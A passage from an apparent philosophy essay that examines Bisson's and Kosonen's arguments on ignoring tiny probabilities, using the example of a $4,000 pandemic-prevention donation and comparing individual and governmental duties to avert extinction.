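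A reader of *Summary*, an online outline of Kosonen's paper, doubted that people who care only about results have any reason to consider the group. The same difficulty arose for the missile owners. Kosonen mentions several possible reasons, including that a person's choice may be evidence of what similar people will choose. This helps only if their choices are closely connected. Her dilemma is still a serious problem for state discounters, but some of them may prefer to accept what happens in the missile case.

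### A donation of $4,000

The same estimates imply that giving $4,000 to pandemic prevention has about a one in 125 trillion chance of averting extinction this century. *In Defense of Timidity*, which Keven Bisson presented at McGill University's *Work-in-Progress Session* (2024), uses this figure to argue that individuals need not give priority to the far future. They can save a life with the same money, and Bisson thinks they may ignore a chance that small.

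Bisson treats the threshold as a range because "tiny probability" is as vague as "tall". In one example, the threshold is normally one in a trillion but can move between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion. It may move down, for instance, when an option just below it has a far higher expected value than the options above it. This avoids some of the odd results of a sharp threshold, such as paying hundreds of dollars to remove a one-in-a-trillion flaw from a lottery ticket.

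This flexibility creates a problem for Bisson's example, though. One in 125 trillion is between a quadrillionth and a trillionth, so it falls within the range. Kosonen quotes an estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives, which would make the donation worth eight billion lives on average, compared with one life from the nets. Bisson's rule would then allow a threshold low enough to count the donation. Bisson also assumes tail discounting, which would probably count the donation's effect in full. To ignore the donation reliably, Bisson would have to ignore small changes in probability as such, which leads to the circular preferences that Cibinel and Tarsney described.

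Bisson concludes that wealthy societies have a duty to protect humanity from extinction but individual donors do not, because only a society's contribution is large enough to count. The pandemic estimate assumes that spending $250 billion on health care would lower the chance of extinction by about one in two million. That equals 62.5 million donations of $4,000. A government should therefore count the effect of the whole programme, even though each of 62.5 million people who paid for it could have ignored their own share.

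Even one in two million is below the level at which many regulators disregard a risk. Reducing the risk of extinction by that much would save 4,000 of the eight billion people now alive in expectation, at a cost of more than $60 million each. A government that cared only about people now alive would not buy the programme to protect against extinction, even if it counted every probability in full, though it might still buy it to prevent ordinary epidemics. If the government also counts 140 trillion future people, roughly the number who would live if humanity lasted another million years, the same reduction in risk would save 70 million lives in expectation. That is slightly more than the 62.5 million that nets could save for the same money, if enough people still needed them.
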